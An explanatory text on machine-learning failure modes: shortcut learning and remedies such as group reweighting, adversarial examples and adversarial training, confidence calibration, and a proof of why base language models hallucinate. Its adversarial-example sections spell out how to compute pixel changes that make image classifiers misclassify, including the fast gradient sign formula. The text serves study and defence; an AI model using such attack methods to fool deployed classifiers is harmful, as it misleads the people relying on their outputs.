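The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from smoothing, and Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. But the shuffle was the stronger alteration. By the team's measurements, it left about 18% of the shape, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. Some of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6% may therefore reflect how much information each alteration removed.

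This affects the comparison with people less, because people and networks saw the same altered images. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by about a fiftieth. So the network depended on texture much more than people did, even if texture was not its main cue. The results weaken the idea that this dependence is built into convolutional networks, since modern training reduced it without changing the design. However, modern training often includes alterations that resemble the shuffling, such as covering part of an image, which may make the improvement look larger than it is.

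Relying on texture can be reasonable, because a cue becomes a shortcut only when it stops predicting the label in the cases that matter. When Burgert and colleagues trained networks on aerial and satellite images, texture mattered much more than it did for everyday photographs, which makes sense if the task is to tell fields from housing. Networks trained on most of the medical image collections depended heavily on colour. For skin lesions, Burgert and colleagues cite a warning from Lucieri and colleagues that pushing a network towards shape may be counterproductive.

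### Giving exceptions more weight

If developers know the background of every training photograph, they can weight the examples so that each combination of bird and background counts equally. In the worked example, the first gradient on the background weight is then 0.5 × (−1.5) + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0, while the gradient on shape is still −0.5. After one step, the weights are (0.5, 0), and the model classifies every photograph correctly.

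Weighting the groups equally works less well for a model that can memorise its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained models of different sizes this way on Waterbirds. A small model misclassified 26.6% of the images in its worst group. Models large enough to fit every training image misclassified at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. The researchers also trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. The worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for networks that fitted all the training data.

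Sagawa and colleagues argue that training tends towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. Suppose that, of 10,000 photographs, 500 are exceptions with misleading backgrounds, and the bird is hard to make out in 1,000. A model that relies on the background has to memorise the 500 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise the 1,000 unclear photographs. Giving the exceptions extra weight in training does not change these numbers.

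Discarding ordinary photographs leaves most of the data unused, but it changes how many pictures a model has to memorise. If developers keep all 500 exceptions and only 500 ordinary photographs, a model that relies on the background still has to memorise 500 pictures, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise only about 100. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on a balanced selection of less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

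Another method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), trains the model to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It needs the same information as equal weighting. Bayat and colleagues developed memorisation-aware training (MAT), which does not need group labels for the training data. They train two networks, each on a random half of the examples, and test each network on the other half. An example that a network gets wrong in this test is likely to be an exception, so MAT gives it more weight when training the final model.

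The table shows some of their worst-group accuracy results. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or non-toxic. "Validation" means the held-out examples that developers use to choose between versions of a model.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.2 |
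| Ordinary training | Validation | 72.6 | 47.2 | 69.5 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| MAT | Validation | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.0 |
| MAT | None | 88.1 | 89.9 | 68.1 |

MAT did well on the two image collections even without group labels. On CivilComments, nearly all of its advantage disappeared when the developers had no group labels for choosing a version. MAT also lowered average accuracy, from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds when group labels were available for validation.

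Pezeshki and colleagues' method, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty for large scores to the loss. In the worked example, a score of 4.55 on an ordinary photograph would add to the loss, so the model would stay less confident about these photographs, which would keep contributing to the gradient for shape. The method raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 23.7% to 68.4% and worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%. Developers do not need to identify the shortcut to use the method. But the researchers chose the settings for the digit experiment using the test conditions, which developers would not normally know in advance.

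### Retraining the last layer and varying the data

A remedy that needs less computation is to retrain only the network's last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers have extracted. The retraining uses a small set of examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) lists this method among the standard ones and credits it to a 2022 paper by Kirichenko and colleagues.

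Retraining the last layer can work only if the network has already learned the true cue but gives it too little weight. Burgert and colleagues cite some evidence that this happens, from earlier studies in which the deeper layers of networks contained information about shape that the final classification did not consistently use. But in Shah and colleagues' tests, the networks seemed not to use the complex cues at all, and a new last layer cannot combine features that the earlier layers have not extracted. Retraining also requires developers to know the shortcut well enough to collect examples without it.

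The most direct remedy is more varied training data, such as pictures of cows on beaches and X-rays from many hospitals. A larger data set is not enough if it has the same gaps. Geirhos and colleagues note that very large data sets usually still contain shortcuts, but that networks relied less on texture when the training images were changed to block that shortcut.

Data from several sources can help even when nobody has identified the shortcut. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, favours cues whose relation to the label stays the same across sources. On the coloured digits, it reached 67.1% accuracy after training on two sets of images in which colour matched the label at different rates. For this method to work, developers have to know which source each example came from, and the shortcut has to vary between sources.

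Deleting a cue often fails to remove a bias because other cues can stand in for it. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool, trained on the company's past decisions, that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have solved the problem, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group may not be enough either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, networks can do worse on one group if its examples are more complex for them to learn.

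### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Most of these remedies require someone to discover the shortcut first. Developers often look for it with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected a prediction. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) warns that these maps can fail basic checks or change after tiny alterations to the image, and that people cannot notice some of the cues. Its method searches for small regions that change the network's decision when altered, then uses the altered images as extra training data.

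Another recent method looks for recurring sounds in the parts of a recording that most affect a classifier's decisions. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a test with five artificial shortcuts, of which the classifiers learned four. The method clearly identified three of these, but reported the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that had not learned a shortcut. These results are promising, but the shortcuts in a real data set may be subtler than artificial ones.

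Shortcuts remain a problem in newer systems. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) cites evidence that reliance on them is common across machine learning benchmarks. In *Spurious Tool Use*, language models that could call outside tools learned to associate certain cues with using a tool, whether or not the task required one. The proposed remedy is to reward tool use that the task needs, which requires someone to judge when a tool is needed.

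### Shortcuts in people and animals

Animals and people use shortcuts too. Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for appearing to do arithmetic, tapped its hoof in response to small, unconscious signals from its trainer. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. They also compare networks with students who memorise a textbook, and so do well in many multiple-choice exams but badly in essays.

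Gradient starvation closely resembles what psychologists call blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a second signal predicts food equally well. The gradient formula has a similar effect because, once a model predicts correctly from one cue, little error remains from which to learn another.

People also use backgrounds, but depend on them less than networks do. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, but their accuracy falls much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. One likely reason is that human knowledge comes from a lifetime of varied experience, as Xu and colleagues point out, rather than from a single labelled collection. Someone who has seen cows in fields, barns, films and picture books has had many chances to learn that grass is not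 part of a cow.

People also usually know what the task is. A person sorting stars from moons assumes that shape matters and position does not, but a network cannot infer this from the training images alone. A doctor who knows that one hospital has more pneumonia can use that fact, and because she knows why it is useful, she can disregard it when a patient arrives from somewhere else. The pneumonia network had only the X-rays and their labels, and nothing in them marked the hospital's token as a less valid clue than a shadow on the lung.

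## Small input changes that alter a model's answer

The hospital token that the pneumonia network relied on is easy to see once someone points it out, but networks also respond to changes that people can hardly see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. With images, this usually means small changes to the colour values of many pixels, which leave the picture looking the same or a little grainy.

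A wrong answer is hard to define here, because the altered picture is no longer a photograph of anything. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018) count a model as wrong if its answer differs from the label that people gave the unaltered picture. This assumes that the change is too small to turn one object into another. They point out that the definition doesn't require the change to be invisible.

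### How researchers found them

Training changes a network's parameters to lower its loss on a fixed set of images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead kept a trained network's parameters fixed and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. They found one for every network and image they tried. AlexNet, for example, classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. The typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

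On handwritten digits, deliberately chosen changes with a typical size of 0.063 made a network misclassify every image. Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. Even when random noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits hardly readable, the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The altered images also caused errors in networks that weren't used to make them. Changes designed for one digit network made a smaller network misclassify 20.3% of the images, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors in it. Some changes also worked on networks trained on entirely separate examples, so their effect can't depend only on accidents in one network's training.

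### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation that already applies to linear models. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values, and a model multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, is 0.1. An attacker lowers each pixel by 0.01 where the weight is positive and raises it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score down, and the total is

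0.01 × (sum of the absolute weights) = 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 10

Suppose a logistic classifier scores a 10,000-pixel image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces the total by 10. A score of 5 becomes −5, and the logistic formula turns a probability of 0.993 into 0.007. If the direction of each change were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.1. The effect of a deliberate change grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than 0.01.

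For a deep network, the attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each pixel. Backpropagation gives this if it continues one step further back, to the input. In the logistic model, the gradient for an input is (prediction − label) × weight. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss for each pixel)

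A logistic model that distinguishes handwritten 3s and 7s misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the images altered with ε = 0.25. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered with the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits.

The method treats the network as linear near each image, so its success is some evidence that networks are roughly linear there. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many image networks are made up of a huge number of linear pieces, and the response would be exactly linear only if the original and altered images lay on the same piece. The paper found that the straight path between them crosses many pieces, more than paths in random directions do, so the response is not exactly linear. But the response can change slope many times along the path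 and still rise steadily, so small effects could still add up roughly as Goodfellow and colleagues described.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why training would give weight to thousands of faint pixel differences in the first place.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks use faint patterns because those patterns predict the label.

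Suppose that each of the 10,000 pixels in cat photographs is on average 0.005 lighter or darker than usual, in a fixed pattern, and that the pattern is reversed in dog photographs. Each pixel also varies by about 0.1 for other reasons, so a person would not notice the pattern. A linear model can give each pixel a weight of 0.1 if it tends to be lighter in cat photographs and −0.1 if it tends to be darker. Its average score is then 5 for cats and −5 for dogs. If the pixels vary independently, the score's standard deviation is only 1, so the model is almost never wrong on ordinary photographs. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 can move a typical dog photograph's score from −5 to 5.

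Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern like this a useful, non-robust feature. A feature is any number that a model can calculate from the image. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after someone changes every image in the most damaging way allowed.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They took each training picture, say of a dog, and picked a new label, say "cat". They altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and stored it with the label "cat". To a person, it was still a picture of a dog with the wrong label. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet.

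| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (%) | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, same new label for the whole class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the last row, every dog might have the label "cat", so everything people can see in the pictures points to the wrong answer. A network that had learned only from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and be wrong nearly every time. The actual network was right 43.7% of the time, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned a pattern from the faint changes that also occurs in real pictures of cats.

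This also helps explain why the same altered image causes errors in separate networks, since networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from them were also misled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. Such a pattern can keep working on new photographs and fail only when someone interferes with it, unlike a shortcut such as the grass behind a cow.

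### What later work disputed

The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network could not learn to classify ordinary images, so some adversarial examples seem to be simply faults in the model. They also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that a little visible information about the new label leaked into the version with random labels. The leak can explain only a small part of the 63.3%, and it doesn't affect the version with fixed labels, where the visible information is misleading.

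Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argue that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns, so they also tested self-supervised methods. On small ImageNet pictures, networks trained with labels on the faint patterns alone kept 64.5% of the accuracy they reached with natural images, while networks that learned by removing noise from pictures kept only 14.1%. With the robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. The researchers concluded that the faint patterns are more like shortcuts specific to supervised learning than truly useful features.

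Ilyas and colleagues had extracted those patterns from a network trained with labels, so it isn't very surprising that other methods made less use of them. The original finding also stands, because the patterns did predict the labels of ordinary test images. Li and colleagues' other result is more damaging. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on images containing only robust features produces a robust network, but Li and colleagues found little of this robustness under stronger attacks. Removing fragile patterns from the data may therefore not be enough to make a network robust.

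### Whether the same changes affect people

Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues designed changes that misled ten networks at once, hoping they would also mislead people. They also gave the networks a first layer that blurs an image roughly as the eye does. Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterned masks, and chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes were as large as 32 of the 255 brightness steps, enough for people to notice. For comparison, the researchers flipped the same changes upside down before adding them to the picture, so that they had almost no effect on networks.

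People made more mistakes when the changes were the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The estimated increase in the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval), with an effect size of 0.66 standard deviations.

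Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the changes had simply damaged the pictures. They showed people pictures of neither animal, such as an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and asked "cat or dog?" More than half the time, people chose the answer that the change was designed to produce, which general damage would not explain.

Given unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest this may be because the brain has feedback connections, which the networks lacked. But they also say people might be as vulnerable as the networks to changes that nobody yet knows how to find.

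In their later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and set no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the picture showed neither of the classes that the versions had been pushed towards, so participants might have to choose the more cat-like of two versions of an omelette picture. The 389 participants chose the version pushed towards the named class 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. For changes of only two steps, people chose that version 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the changes did so 85.3% of the time.

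So people respond to some of the same faint patterns, but far more weakly. When asked directly what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps. Inattention probably lowered the 52% a little, since participants who aren't looking will be right half the time. But it is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Studies with more obviously strange images are harder to interpret. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) argued that people can often tell which wrong label a machine will give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that people agreed only weakly with the machine, and at close to chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues' design is less open to this objection, because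 both pictures came from the same original and which one people preferred depended on the question.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimax problem, which means making the worst case as good as possible:

minimise, over the parameters, the average of [the highest loss that any allowed change to the image can cause]

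An allowed change usually moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount. For each batch, the training program first takes several small gradient steps on the images to raise the loss, returning any pixel that exceeds the limit to that limit. It then takes an ordinary step on the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, using the original labels. With three steps on the images, each training step takes about four forward and backward passes instead of one.

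Training a model with random noise protects it much less than adversarial training, which uses changes chosen to cause errors. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version of adversarial training, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size, the error rate stayed above 86%.

The cat and dog example shows why adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered photographs. The faint pattern adds 5 to the score for the correct label on average, but the worst allowed change subtracts 10, so adversarial training pushes the weights on that pattern to zero. Suppose the model can also use the animal's shape, which an attacker can barely alter but which is clear in only 90% of photographs and misleading in the rest. The adversarially trained model relies on shape and is right about 90% of the time, with or without an attack.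 The ordinary model is right on nearly all unaltered photographs but wrong on almost all attacked ones.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that ordinary accuracy fell as training allowed larger changes to the inputs, and argued that this may be inevitable because accuracy and robustness are different goals. The trade-off isn't inevitable on every task, though. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task where a model can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only adversarial training produces such a model. On Goodfellow and colleagues' digits, adversarial training lowered the ordinary error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%.

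### How robust image models are now

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 hardened models from a public leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. The hardened models that he could match to an ordinarily trained model of the same design were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

The table combines his figures with results for Swin-L, a strong hardened network, from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), and for CLIP from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025). The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The CLIP tests also used other data sets, so only the two CLIP rows are comparable with each other.

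| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust model | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 hardened models | 87.5 | 53.4 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet, average of 30 hardened models | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| CLIP, no defence | 64.4 | 4.9 |
| CLIP, after adversarial training | 45.6 | 30.4 |

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a model's error under attack into its ordinary error and a boundary error, which is the share of images the model gets right until someone alters them. For Swin-L, the ordinary error is 20.3% and the boundary error is 17.4%, for a total of 37.7%.

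Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack in 2017, and later tests use stronger attacks. But 100% may be the wrong target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts a ceiling that larger models and more data will not overcome. People also misclassified many of the altered images that its best model got wrong. The allowed changes can evidently destroy the object in such tiny pictures, and the original label is then no longer a fair standard.

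Training on huge collections of images and text has not solved the problem by itself. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) describes models like CLIP as still highly vulnerable. Newer defences lose less accuracy on unaltered images. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), versions of a method called R-Adapt kept 64% to 67% accuracy on such images across 16 data sets, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier defences. The best version averaged 57.2% accuracy under attack. These results are for CLIP-type models and may not apply to general-purpose language models that accept images.

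A robust model doesn't necessarily classify images as people do either. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet networks confidently classified differently, one as a lion and the other as a race car, for example. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time on its own pictures. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two networks, so the result is less striking than it sounds.

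The results for 17 other hardened networks are more informative because those networks were not used to make the pictures. They matched a participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were selected because hardened networks disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

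## Confidence, unfamiliar inputs and invented facts

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it chooses. Goodfellow and colleagues' network misread most of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A patient who sees "97.6%" beside a diagnosis will expect about one in forty such diagnoses to be wrong. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how the developers trained the model and how closely the case resembles the training data.

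### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(the answer is right, given a confidence of p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Out of 100 answers with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should therefore be right. Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into ranges, called bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. In a made-up example with 100 answers:

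| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence (%) | Right (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95 | 90 | 5 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 percentage points

Every gap counts as positive, so overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another. The two can still cancel within a bin, so the result depends somewhat on where the bin boundaries are.

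A model's confidence scores can be calibrated and still be useless for picking out likely errors. Esteva and colleagues' skin lesion network was right on 55.4% of its test cases. If it had given every diagnosis a confidence of 55.4%, it would have been perfectly calibrated on that test, but a doctor could not have used the scores to decide which diagnoses to check.

### How training produces calibration and then spoils it

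Cross-entropy favours calibration because, as shown earlier, it is lowest when the predicted probability of a label equals the share of cases with that label, both for a single input and for a group of cases. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 in a group of cases where the label is "yes" only 70% of the time. Lowering these predictions to 0.7 reduces the average loss, even if the model gets no better at telling the "yes" cases from the others. A model flexible enough to make such adjustments should therefore end up calibrated on its training examples.

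A model's confidence may not match its accuracy on new examples, because a large network that has memorised its training labels can keep lowering the training loss just by becoming more confident.

Guo and colleagues saw this happen while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the cross-entropy on the same images rose because the network's probability estimates got worse. A finished network of this kind had a calibration error of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998. Deeper and wider networks were generally worse calibrated, and so were networks trained with a smaller penalty on large weights, though the researchers did not claim to have proved the cause.

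The paper's remedy, temperature scaling, takes a fraction of a second. It divides all of a trained network's scores by one number T, the temperature, before the program turns them into probabilities. In a two-class model, a score of 4 gives a probability of 98.2%. With T = 2, the score becomes 2 and the probability 88.1%. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. For the 110-layer network, this cut the calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

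Changing a single number corrects much of the problem, which suggests that the network's confidence was mostly too high for all kinds of images, rather than wrong in a different way for each. But the 2017 study doesn't establish that modern networks in general are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer designs, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

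The temperature is chosen using held-out examples, and it is right only for cases like them. The same 2021 paper cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration got worse as the test images differed more from the training distribution. Similarly, two copies of D'Amour and colleagues' eye disease network were about equally well calibrated on images from familiar cameras, but their calibration differed on images from a new one.

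### High confidence far from the data

Some networks become more confident the further an input is from anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLUs, which are units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each one. If all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a growing number α, the image eventually enters a region it never leaves, where each class's score changes linearly with α.

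Suppose that on this last piece the scores for two classes are 2α + 1 and α + 3. The logistic formula turns their difference, α − 2, into a probability for the first class. This probability is 27% at α = 1 and 99.97% at α = 10, and it approaches 100% as α grows. Temperature scaling can't prevent this rise, because dividing by a fixed temperature T gives (α − 2)/T, which also grows without limit. The proof requires only that no two classes respond to the input in exactly the same way.

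Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so real images cannot be scaled up forever and the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on ordinary images. The table shows the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and of a version that they also trained to give every class equal probability on images of noise.

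| Images | Ordinary training (%) | Also trained on noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| Random noise | 82.5 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 11.2 |

The ordinary network classified pictures of house numbers as kinds of animal or vehicle, with an average confidence of 80%. Its confidence was higher on familiar images, so users had some warning, but anyone who took the 80% literally would have been badly misled. Part of the reason is that the probabilities only compare the ten classes with each other and must add up to one, and there is no class for "something else".

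Training on noise reduced confidence on noise and house numbers without raising the error rate, but it made almost no difference for classrooms and CIFAR-100 objects. These photographs resemble the training images much more than noise does, and a camera in use is likely to record unfamiliar inputs of this kind. Even the retrained network became highly confident when the researchers scaled the noise up far enough, as the theorem predicts.

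Changing the network's design can prevent arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that its probability eventually outweighs those of the original classes as the input moves away from the data. This guarantee concerns extremely distant inputs, so it doesn't settle how the network will respond to a classroom.

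### Why a base model invents facts

Language models have a related problem called hallucination, in which they state plausible falsehoods as if they were true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

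Their explanation starts with the base model, the product of the first training stage, which learns to predict text. They compare the task of generating true statements with an easier one, deciding whether a given statement is valid. In this second task, half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do it: the statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

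err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the base model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements misclassified in the "Is-It-Valid" task.
- |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |E| is the number that are errors.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total share of the training distribution.

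The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Half the statements in the task are valid and half are errors, so twice the misclassification rate is the share of valid statements that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the total probability that the model gives to accepted errors is at least their share of all errors. The rejected valid statements' share of the training distribution differs by at most δ from the total probability that the model gives to all rejected statements. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is the probability of rejected errors. Adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the model's error rate, and rearranging gives the bound.

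### The birthday example

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a classifier can do no better than chance on statements about it, and it gets half of them wrong. Suppose 20% of birthday questions concern such people, and the classifier is perfect on all the others. Then err_iiv is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. The bound becomes

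err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 0.005 − δ = 0.195 − δ

A well-calibrated base model, for which δ is near zero, would invent at least about 19.5% of its answers.

Developers can't directly count the facts missing from their data, but they can use facts that appear only once to estimate what share of further statements would give a missing fact. Suppose a developer removes one statement of someone's birthday at random from a large training set. If the fact appeared only there, it is now missing. So if 20% of the birthday statements give a fact that appears nowhere else, about 20% of further statements from the same source would give new facts. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

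This is why, if 20% of facts are seen once, at least about 20% of answers will be invented. The full theorem subtracts another term for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples this term is 0.118, which lowers the bound from 19.5% to 7.7%. With a billion it is 0.005. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, so no proof could raise the bound by much under the same assumptions.

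### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, but the researchers expect them to make matters worse, so this assumption doesn't weaken the conclusion. The more important assumption is that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that every possible answer is equally likely and no fact gives a clue to another. Birthdays fit this description well, but arithmetic doesn't, because a model can learn the rule.

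Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but they are harder to explain. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and pointed out that most publications appear many times in a large collection of text. The birthday argument, which relies on counting facts seen once, therefore gives no reason to expect invented references. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three invented one. A model's limited capacity may explain such cases.

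The remaining assumption is that δ is small. There is a good reason to expect this after training with cross-entropy. Take the statements with a probability above 1/|E|, and call their total probability a under the model and b in the training distribution. Multiplying all their probabilities by a number s, then rescaling so that everything adds up to one, changes the loss by

−b ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)a)

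At s = 1, the slope of this expression is a − b. If a and b differ, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training should bring them together.

Both papers support this with a chart from OpenAI, which shows that the base version of GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The chart is limited evidence because δ concerns the probabilities of whole statements that a model generates, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the chart measures something different from the calibration they study.

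A program can avoid hallucinating despite the bound. One that replies "I don't know" to everything never makes an error. The formula allows this because the program gives all its probability to a reply that is rare in the training text, which makes δ close to one. A more useful program could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums and decline to answer anything else. The bound does not force errors on either program because both are badly calibrated as predictors of text. A base model's errors come from its success at predicting text, the task it was trained on, and later training has to teach it something else.

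### Later training and calibration

In OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 was much less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. Kalai and Vempala suggest that this was a trade-off for fewer hallucinations, since a model that no longer imitates the training text can decline to answer where the text would have contained a date.

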